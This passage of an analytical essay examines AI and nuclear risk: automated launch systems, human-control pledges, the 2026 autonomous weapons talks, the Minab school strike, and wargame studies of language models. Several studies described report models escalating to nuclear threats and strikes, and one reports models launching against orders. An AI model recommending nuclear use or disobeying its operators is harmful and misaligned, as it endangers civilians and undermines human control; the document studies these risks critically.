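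Software could also correct human mistakes. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence among four biases that authoritarian leaders are especially free to act on, and a system that kept showing such a leader the innocent explanation for a warning might help. The European Leadership Network (2026), a think tank, ran a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis to study how human and machine biases affect each other, with participants including military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Such a workshop can reveal problems, but not how common they would be. Officers can trust a machine's advice too much, or ignore good advice because it comes from a machine, and there is little evidence about which error they make more often. Simulations in which language models make the decisions don't provide that evidence, because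 they involve no humans who could trust or distrust the models.

Better tracking threatens deterrence more directly. McNamara thought an American first strike too risky because a single Soviet missile might survive in the forest. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that AI, combined with satellites, drones and hacked phones, can now follow and destroy moving targets that nobody could reliably track until recently, including submarines and many missiles. A government that believed, rightly or wrongly, that an enemy could find and destroy its hidden weapons might fire them early in a crisis or allow local commanders to do so.

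Bracken explains the method through car insurers, whose phone apps record how a customer accelerates and brakes and can tell a parent at the wheel from a teenager. The comparison makes the technique clear but exaggerates how easy it would be at sea, because drivers install the app themselves to get a discount, while a submarine's crew tries to give off no signal. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treats transparent oceans as something future AI might bring, and Bracken expects every improvement in tracking to provoke a counter-measure. The same sensors could also help Washington and Moscow count each other's launchers now that New START has expired, and could show in a crisis that a rival's forces had not moved.

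During the war in Ukraine, Russia falsely claimed that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and President Zelensky alleged that Russia had planted explosives at a nuclear power plant. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI-powered fakes have amplified this kind of rhetoric. But officials made both claims openly and didn't need forgeries to do so. A fake video would probably do most of its harm by misleading the public, who might then demand retaliation. AI can also help analysts detect forgeries, and a leader with a working hotline can ask the other side what is going on.

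A cyber intrusion into nuclear command and control could do more harm than a fake video, because the false report would come from a government's own sensors. Even an intruder who changes nothing creates a danger, because a government that finds foreign code in its command network cannot easily tell whether it is meant for spying or for preventing retaliation. AI adds another weak point, since opponents can mislead it by manipulating the data it receives. According to AI Frontiers, engineers have found this very hard to prevent. But defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. No publicly known nuclear alert began with a cyber attack, although governments would have good reason to keep one secret.

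Conventional weapons can also reach command systems. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke a nuclear response, and writes that India made such an attack on Pakistan in 2025. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case shows that states will take the risk, but not how large it is.

The evidence is strongest for the risks of haste and misplaced trust, because soldiers already work with very fast software and early-warning systems have a long record of false alarms. There is less evidence for the risk from using AI to track nuclear weapons, but it could do more damage because deterrence depends on some of those weapons surviving a first strike.

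### Giving up control on purpose

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats more convincing. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the war would destroy the leader's own country. If a computer were set to launch the weapons as soon as the enemy took a specified action, the leader could no longer back down, so the enemy might take the threat more seriously.

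Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, used survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. They found that it can, but only in limited circumstances. The study appeared in a journal in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz apply the finding to a case in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Fear of mutual destruction and the norm against nuclear use normally make such a threat hard to believe, but automation could make it more believable.

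It makes sense to ask British politicians, because a threat works only if its targets believe it, but their answers don't show whether a Russian leader would take the gamble. Nobody could stop a computer without a human override from launching on a false alarm, and the leader who installed it would live with that risk every day.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs a "dead hand", an automated system that would ensure retaliation even if an attack on Washington killed the country's leaders. Such a system might reassure a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war, and so remove a reason to strike first. But better-protected leaders and communications would serve the same purpose with less risk of an accidental launch.

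### The promise of human control

**Human control** is the requirement that a person, not a machine, decide whether to use force or nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Kimball describes a growing international consensus on the principle but calls it necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules for applying it or a way to hold anyone to account.

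The norm of human control over nuclear weapons is young and has never fully formed, rather than eroded, but that may be just as dangerous. Some governments accept it in words, and no government openly claims the right to let a machine decide. However, the norm has little institutional support, and it dropped out of the final draft at the NPT conference in May.

Nobody outside a government can easily check whether it is keeping its promise of human control. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. They can't count software, and no nuclear power would let a rival study its command system, since that would show the rival how to disable it. A later update could also give a program that only offers advice the power to launch weapons.

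Even with complete access, human control could be only a formality. A president with four minutes to decide and a single recommended option would still count as being in control, so a nuclear war could start this way even if every government kept its promise.

The promise of human control is probably easier to enforce when a state automates its forces to frighten an opponent than when it automates to save time. To frighten an opponent, the state has to reveal the system, and other governments can then object, as China and India objected to Russia's nuclear threats. A state that automates to save time has good reason to keep the system secret. The declarations are therefore a better safeguard against nuclear blackmail than against haste. They may also help officials who want to resist automation inside their own governments, and they require very little of the governments that make them.

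### The autonomous weapons conference of November 2026

The rules for conventional weapons are further behind. Autonomous weapons systems identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that a draft text from March 2026 would have required "context appropriate human judgment and control". This wording gives wide discretion to whoever decides what is appropriate.

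The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. A few weeks earlier, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, a sign of wide support (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft within a year.

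Russia held up the opening with a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Like the NPT conference, the convention works by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the text as it became weaker:

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
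| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or, as an alternative, "consider and formulate" a protocol or some other "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
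| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. The states have not decided whether it will be legally binding. According to the legal news site JURIST, the experts will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework when they finish.

Russia and the United States both opposed a binding mandate. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations, and Russia opposed the word "negotiate" to the end. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, by Løvold's account, helped to weaken the text. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, mentions objections only from Russia in the last hours. Under a consensus rule, a government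 that agrees with someone else's veto can stay silent, so the talks don't show whether Washington would have blocked the stronger text alone.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count made halfway through the conference. JURIST describes the 98 more exactly as states that support negotiating binding rules or are merely open to it. They are still about half the world's countries, well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to spread quickly. But the states that matter most to this norm are those that have the technology, and Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026) names the United States and Russia as the leading opponents of a binding agreement. A norm against autonomous weapons has therefore never formed among these states, so it has not eroded there.

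The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, defends the compromise as a significant step forward. Its foreign ministry says the result shows that progress is still possible despite geopolitical tensions, and that the need for consensus made an immediate mandate for binding rules impossible. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) adds that all the main military powers took part. Thöni told the news agency AFP that the coming talks should settle which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

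Most organisations that had pressed for a treaty were disappointed. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it lacked the urgent measures needed while the technology advances quickly.

Switzerland is right that a mandate which includes Russia and the United States has some value, and that the negotiators could not have agreed on a tougher one. But either country can block the result in 2028, as it could in 2026, and militaries will have two more years to build weapons they will be reluctant to give up. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now look for them elsewhere. The landmine treaty shows that this can work without the United States. The nuclear ban treaty is less encouraging, since no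 nuclear-armed state has joined it.

None of this would have directly restricted nuclear launches. The conference matters to nuclear risk mainly because autonomous conventional weapons might one day find and attack missile launchers, radars or command posts. Its poor result is a greater loss for civilians in ordinary wars than for the prevention of a global catastrophe.

### The strike on the school in Minab

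On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based largely on a Bloomberg investigation.

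Press reports broadly agree that outdated intelligence was part of the cause. The school had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a legitimate military target, although satellite images show that it had been separate from the base since at least 2016, with its own fence and playgrounds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March an American official blamed an intelligence error about the location. The military had also overlooked a note that identified the building as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

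Sources disagree about whether AI was partly to blame for the strike. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should attack a target and with what weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains. Semafor's sources blamed humans. Reviewers who relied on old information, without comparing old and new satellite photographs, had little reason to doubt the target. In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who blamed outdated images and staff cuts but also overreliance on AI.

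Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. By November the company was presenting its targeting technology as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Maven contains Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*.

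Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true, because software can work as its makers intended and still pass on a wrong label from an old database. "Too much reliance" is a criticism of the people who stopped checking, or who no longer had time to check. Only the Pentagon's review could show how Maven handled this target and what the reviewers saw, and the Pentagon had not published it by late November. For now, Minab is good evidence that AI-assisted targeting does not prevent this kind of error, but weak evidence that AI caused it.

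The decline in American safeguards is easier to document. After strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. Special teams helped commanders plan attacks, check that targets were military and list places not to strike, including schools. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut these teams by 90 percent. An article in Lawfare argues that the strike appears to be the kind of mistake the earlier practices were meant to prevent. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

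This is much closer to the erosion of a norm than anything that happened in Geneva. The United States had accepted a duty to take care and built an organisation to carry it out, then dismantled most of that organisation. It is uncertain whether the teams would have saved the school, but schools were the kind of site they looked for.

### Whether weak rules make AI more dangerous

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson. At that scale, small error rates matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in every thousand in a database is wrong. Compare an army that strikes 100 targets a day with one that uses AI to strike 1,000, and reviewers who catch nine errors out of ten with no reviewers at all:

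| Wrong strikes in 100 days | Reviewers catch nine errors in ten | No review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 targets a day | 10 | 100 |

Either change alone adds nine wrong strikes. Together they add 99, far more than the sum of 18, because each change multiplies the number of wrong strikes by ten, whether or not the other is present. In that sense the two changes don't interact. But the example assumes that reviewers stay as careful at ten times the pace. If the same few people have to check ten times as many targets, they will miss a larger share of the errors, and the two changes together will add more than 99 wrong strikes.

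AI could also improve the checks. The Decoder mentions software that would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a human, which might well have caught the school in Minab. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced harm to civilians, which increased. The increase may have had other causes, such as more strikes, but it doesn't support the hope that better software makes up for weaker rules.

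Weak rules therefore make AI more dangerous in conventional targeting. They also make it more dangerous in automated nuclear threats, because a government is more likely to build a dead hand if it expects nobody to object.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed the most competent humans at every mental task, could lead to war. If governments believed that AGI would let its owner dominate the world, they would have a reason to start a war before a rival obtained it, even if that belief were false. The danger is greatest when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others, and such promises depend on norms and on ways to check them. The paper also argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so restraint by one side might spread.

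A firm rule of human control would do less about errors in nuclear warning. It would prevent a machine from launching on a false alarm, but it would not give a president more time or better information. Rules about how nuclear forces operate would help more. Kimball wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to build automatic "firebreaks" into command systems to block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. If leaders did not have to respond within minutes, they would have time to question a machine's warning. Having more time would have made the world safer before AI, too, which suggests that the short deadline is a larger part of the problem than the software.

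Tracking depends least on rules. States have always watched one another's forces, and no widely accepted norm forbids it. Even if two governments kept every promise about human control, each could still know that the other's sensors were getting better at finding its submarines.

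## Whether AI models share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons

AI models show some reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but how much depends on the model, the question and the language in which the model reasons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of their answers about crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played simulated crises against each other, and at least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers designed their tests and counted the results.

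All these systems are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. "Reluctance" here means only that a model chooses nuclear options less often than their military advantages would suggest, not that it feels anything.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised human control in some form, but a model could still shape the advice a leader gets. Advice from a model that shares the taboo against nuclear use might include a warning that a strike would anger allies and trading partners, while advice from a model without it might present a strike as one more military option and leave officials to raise any objections. A model could also weaken the norm by suggesting nuclear threats so often that officials get used to them. How much this matters depends on how much officials trust the model, and none of the main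 experiments tested whether a model's advice changes anyone's mind.

### Payne's 21 crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

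On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from an escalation ladder of 30 steps, which Payne adapted from the American strategist Herman Kahn. Eight steps were concessions, down to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres.

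The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Payne also added random accidents. Once a model took any nuclear step, even a signal, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would push its action one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the result but could not tell it was an accident.

The models reached full-scale nuclear war only three times. Only Gemini chose it, in a scenario where both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. Claude threatened the enemy's cities in about two-thirds of its games but never attacked them.

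The models sometimes reduced the violence when they were losing, but none ever made a concession. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

Nuclear pressure rarely made an opponent back down either. The other side de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a nuclear step of any kind. After an action at the level of nuclear use, the rate was 18 percent in one part of the paper and 14 percent in another. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Payne's own essay, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), both give 25 percent as the rate after actual use, but in the paper that figure includes signals.

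### What the 95 percent counts

The study became famous for a figure of 95 percent, and accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to nuclear signalling in its headline, but further down the page Payne says that 95 percent of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning use on the battlefield.

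Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the paper's games (20 of 21), and at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use in the same share. The paper also calls tactical use "less common" than signalling, which is consistent with these equal figures if one counts each model separately. Claude crossed the threshold in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

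However, not every step above that threshold involves using a nuclear weapon. Two are threats against the enemy's homeland, and a model that jumped straight to one of them would be counted as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used one, so actual use may have occurred in as few as 17 games.

The accidents inflate the total further. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and notes that every one made the action more extreme. An accident could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear strike. This criticism is fair, and it matters most for the two full-scale wars that GPT-5.2 did not choose. But accidents cannot explain why Claude and Gemini typically wrote about nuclear use as a practical tool, with no sign that the first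 use of a nuclear weapon was a moral boundary.

Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo was "no impediment" to escalation, but he also finds that the models treated destroying cities as a higher threshold than battlefield strikes. GPT-5.2 stressed that its strikes would avoid population centres even when it was close to the highest level of escalation. This shows some restraint, but the norm since 1945 has been against any use of nuclear weapons.

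### The effect of deadlines

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two types. Without a deadline, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in one of its six games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight of its games and won six.

In one of those games, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

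The deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes. In one, the models read that defeat meant the end of their government and that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Still, GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon in the contest over minerals, where its survival was not at stake, so the deadline probably contributed.

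Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer, which tend to be diplomatic. On his account, this training raises the model's threshold for escalation without forbidding it, and the model can still cross that threshold when defeat is near. He cannot check this from outside OpenAI. Whatever the cause, a safety test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look far more cautious than it was.

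### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of running a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 are about escalation in a crisis and 25 each are about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the role of decision-maker and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

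In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

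The researchers describe this as consistent with the taboo and worry more about the threats. They are right to worry, because routine threats can wear down the norm, and GLM and DeepSeek recommended a threat in about a fifth of their answers.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 percent. Two officials who asked the same model the same question could therefore get different recommendations, one for a nuclear threat and the other for a conventional one. Some of the variation comes from the method, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary, but software in real use often runs with similar settings. Consistent answers were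 also not necessarily cautious, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the option of a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most 8 percentage points. The differences between countries may be realistic, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

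Outside crises, the models' answers resemble the current state of the norms. Every model advised against building a bomb at least 99 percent of the time, but GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control in about 70 percent of answers. That figure may overstate their opposition, because when the researchers let models reject the listed answers on arms control and write their own, all 14 that did so proposed cooperation with conditions.

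### Reasoning in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether language affects a model's advice on using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, a nation called Alpha has nuclear weapons, and its opponent, Beta, has none and cannot retaliate. The first nine rounds of their conflict are fixed, and the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last. If Alpha launches, it wins at once. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect the model "to WIN" and does not mention civilians or morality. Alpha is losing in one version, level with Beta in another, and so far ahead in a third that it does not need to launch.

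Touchent ran nine models 30 times on each version in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was far ahead, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and never in Japanese. In the same situation, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of English runs and 13 percent of Japanese ones. Five other models (GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

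Touchent varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately to find out which was responsible. He used Claude Sonnet and the version in which Alpha is far ahead, and added an instruction to reason in one language or the other. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet launched.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
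| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning made a much larger difference. A poor translation of the question can't explain the difference in the top row, because both results come from the same English prompt. However, just telling the model to reason in English, an instruction unrelated to war, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent.

Touchent suggests that Japanese carries associations from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The language has a family of everyday words for things that survived the bombs, such as pianos, trams and trees. In Japanese, Claude often brought up moral duty and millions of lives unprompted. It did so less in English, where it launched in 1 of 13 runs when it used moral words and in 11 of 17 when it didn't. This difference is suggestive, but the model produces its reasons and its decision together, so the words may not have caused the restraint.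 The word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the models' training data.

Touchent's results are more mixed than his summary, which says the taboo seems absent in English but present in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English unless Alpha was losing, while Claude Sonnet launched in 90 percent of Japanese runs when Alpha was losing. Avoiding English does not always reduce launches, because French and Portuguese raised Gemini Pro's launch rate to 100 percent when Alpha was far ahead.

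### Why the results differ

All three experiments included GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, crossed the nuclear threshold in 64 percent of its games in Payne's experiment, and launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the tests.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
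| Task | Play a crisis over many turns | Answer one question | Choose the last move of a game |
| Aim | Hold territory and avoid looking weak | Recommend a course of action | Win |
| Effect of nuclear use | Gains territory but costs forces | Left to the model's judgement | Certain victory at no cost |
| How often models chose it | At least one side reached that level in 20 of 21 games | Under 2% of answers | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on the model and condition |

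Part of the gap comes from whether nuclear use is counted per choice or per game. Payne's games had 329 turns with two players, which is about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the level of tactical use at most 11 percent of the time. At that rate, 97 percent of games would include one. A model can therefore avoid nuclear weapons on most turns and still use one in most games. A low rate per choice is not reassuring, because a real crisis also involves many decisions.

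Touchent told the models to win and made launching the perfect way to win, so a model that launched was following its instructions. He also presented the decision as a board game because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. This was a sensible way to get data, but it removed the refusals, which are themselves a form of restraint.

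The games' most important omission is the reaction of other countries, which is the main way the norm has restrained human leaders. Touchent's game has no third country. Payne's alliance scenario includes allies, but they will desert a leader who backs down, and the rules do not indicate that they would object to a nuclear strike. A human player who took these rules seriously would also have little reason to hold back. The games show that models do not reliably consider other countries' objections when the scenario omits them, but they provide little evidence of how a model would weigh those objections if the scenario included them.

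### Comparison with human players

Before any of these experiments, researchers had found that language models escalate. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. They sometimes justified their actions by citing deterrence or the benefits of striking first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar 2025 experiment with twelve later models. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

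Neither experiment compared the models with people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues did, giving language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected the models. But as Jensen and colleagues point out, that game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show which group is more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

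*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations that match human behaviour more closely. They used concrete cases, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, instead of abstract rivals. Nuclear use usually occurred when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it stayed limited. Exercises with human players gave similar results, but some of this agreement may be because Keay had supplied the model with lessons from earlier wargames.

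Abstract games may also make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the researcher John Emery that computer-assisted games lead to more nuclear use because they hide the human suffering. If he is right, Payne's results partly reflect the kind of game he chose, and a fair comparison would use people playing the same game. Some of those people might also choose to use nuclear weapons, since half of the Americans in one version of Slovic's survey accepted a nuclear strike.

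Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models and not about human leaders. They attribute the escalation to the material models learn from. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about how to end a war or accept a defeat.

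That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The leading models presumably learned from much of the same public text, yet in Touchent's English version with the two sides level, Claude Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Later training probably accounts for some of the difference. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 study with Rivera, said in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", and that nobody really knows why. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear powers and also say the cause is unknown. In the benchmark, Gemini chose no escalation in 58 percent of its answers, which suggests that models can at least recommend restraint when a single question offers it.

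### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the leading models in these experiments with more capable ones, and there is little public evidence about how the new models handle nuclear decisions. Greater ability could help a model foresee the consequences of a strike or find reasons for one. The twelve-model study gives no reason to assume that models that reason better will be more restrained.

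Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, informally tested several newer models in November. In one scenario, the enemy is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to prevent it is a strike that will kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when it would kill Iranians and in none of 32 when it would kill Americans. Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave this way. The scenario does not require a nuclear weapon, so it does not test the taboo, but the results suggest that the country involved still affects a model's decisions and that two models from the same company can differ a great deal.

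A military would also add its own instructions, documents and software to a model, and any of these could change its advice as much as a deadline or a switch to Japanese. Jensen and colleagues therefore want each system tested separately, in the form officials will use. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further, arguing that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose, which outsiders can audit. This standard is demanding but reasonable, because the same system may recommend a nuclear threat on one run and not on the next.

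## Whether global warming makes war between nuclear-armed states more likely

AI can affect a nuclear crisis only after one has begun. Premise (4) is that warming also adds danger, and it could do so most directly by making such crises more frequent. There is good evidence that heat and drought make violence somewhat more likely, but nearly all of it comes from fighting within poor countries, and there is very little about wars between states. In South Asia and the Arctic, the two places people mention most often, politics explains most of the present danger, and warming has probably added little so far.

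### What "threat multiplier" means

A **threat multiplier** is a condition that worsens existing causes of conflict but is not enough to cause conflict by itself. In September 2006 the CNA Corporation, a research organisation with roots in the US Navy, asked 11 retired generals and admirals to study climate change. According to the Wilson Center, they concluded after eight months that climate change was a "threat multiplier" that would make volatile regions even less stable. Sherri Goodman, CNA's general counsel, had coined the phrase. BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate* compares it to "force multiplier", a 1990s Pentagon cliché for equipment such as laser-guided bombs.

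Busby (2020), in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, explains that people call climate change a "threat multiplier" to avoid claiming that it causes conflict on its own. That caution is sensible, but it makes the idea hard to test, because any war that follows a drought can be counted as evidence for it and any peaceful drought can be explained by saying there was no threat to multiply.

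The idea is testable only if it predicts that bad weather raises the risk of conflict, and raises it more where other causes of conflict already exist. Finding that vulnerable countries are no more violent after a drought than in normal years would count against it, as would finding that drought has the same effect in rich, well-governed countries as in poor and divided ones. To apply to nuclear war, the idea also has to hold for disputes between governments, which is a separate claim. The retired officers did make that wider kind of claim, predicting that climate change would add to tensions "even in stable regions", but it attracted less attention than the slogan.

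### What the statistics measure

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined 60 studies of violence, from assaults to civil wars. They accepted only studies that compare a place with itself at different times. Norway and Nigeria differ in so many ways that comparing them would reveal almost nothing about climate, but Nigeria in a hot year is very similar to Nigeria in a cooler one. The basic model is:

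conflict in place *i* at time *t* = β × climate in place *i* at time *t* + μ*ᵢ* + θ*ₜ* + error

The term μ covers fixed features of a place, such as its geography, and θ covers changes that affect every place at once, such as shifts in the world economy. The term β is the effect of climate after accounting for both. Wars do not cause hot years, so if violence rises in hot years, the heat is probably part of the reason.

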